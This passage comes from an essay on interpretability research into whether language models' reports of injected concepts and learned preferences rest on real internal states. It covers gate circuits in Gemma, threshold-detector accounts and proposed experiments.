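A direct test would be to inject the same concepts before factual questions whose answer is "no", and record the gates' activity along with the answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection hardly changed such answers in two larger models. If Gemma's answers also hardly changed and its gates stayed active, suppression of the gates would be specific to questions about injections. If the gates were suppressed but the answers stayed the same, other parts of the network would have to be keeping the answer at "no".

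### A threshold detector would also be grounded

In both cases, researchers have traced part of a causal path from an internal state to a report. This is stronger evidence of grounding than the answers alone, but Singh and colleagues also require the model to have a representation of another of its own representations.

Their example is a rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations grow unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend causally on the state, but the rule would work like any other feature that responds to a cue and makes certain words more likely.

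They compare such a feature to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. Calling the strip a representation of temperature does little to explain how it works unless a larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

Gemma doesn't simply detect large activations, because the size of a concept's vector was only weakly related to how often the model detected it (a correlation of −0.15). But the circuit could still be a more complicated threshold detector. In a simplified form, if $g_0$ is a gate's normal activity, $e_j$ the activity of evidence carrier $j$ and $w_j$ how strongly it suppresses the gate, then

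$$g = \max\Big(0,\; g_0 - \sum_j w_j e_j\Big)$$

The model reports an injection when enough gates fall low enough. When the researchers moved the injected vector from the average of the rarely detected concepts towards the average of the easily detected ones, detection stayed low at first and then rose steeply, which fits this account. Such a circuit adds up many weak signs that something is out of place, and none of them needs to mean "my processing is abnormal".

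Researchers could test whether the gates track injections by separating the injection from its usual effects. They could compare the gates' activity during real injections with their activity on "Trial 30", when the model reports apples although nobody has injected anything, and on prompts that evoke a concept through the text. If the gates turned off in all three cases, they would control the claim of detection without specifically tracking injections. A signal that followed real injections even when the model's answer was wrong would be a better candidate for a monitor, especially if the model also used it to hedge or correct its processing.

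Learned preferences pose almost the opposite problem. Attribution similarity is evidence of grounding because choices and reports share components, but a second-order representation should be at least partly separable from the preference it is about. If the report simply reads out the weights that drive the choice, it is grounded in the same way that classifying a film review is grounded in the model's representation of sentiment. Singh and colleagues treat separability as the sign that researchers can look for, though it isn't part of their definition.

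To show both, researchers would need to find a shared cause followed by a separate stage. Changing the preference for quiet washing machines should change the model's choices, the later representation and the report. Changing only the later representation should make the model misdescribe the preference, and perhaps give bad advice about when to trust its choices, while still choosing quiet machines. Researchers would also have to show that this representation was about how the model itself chooses, and not just about Gregor Samsa.
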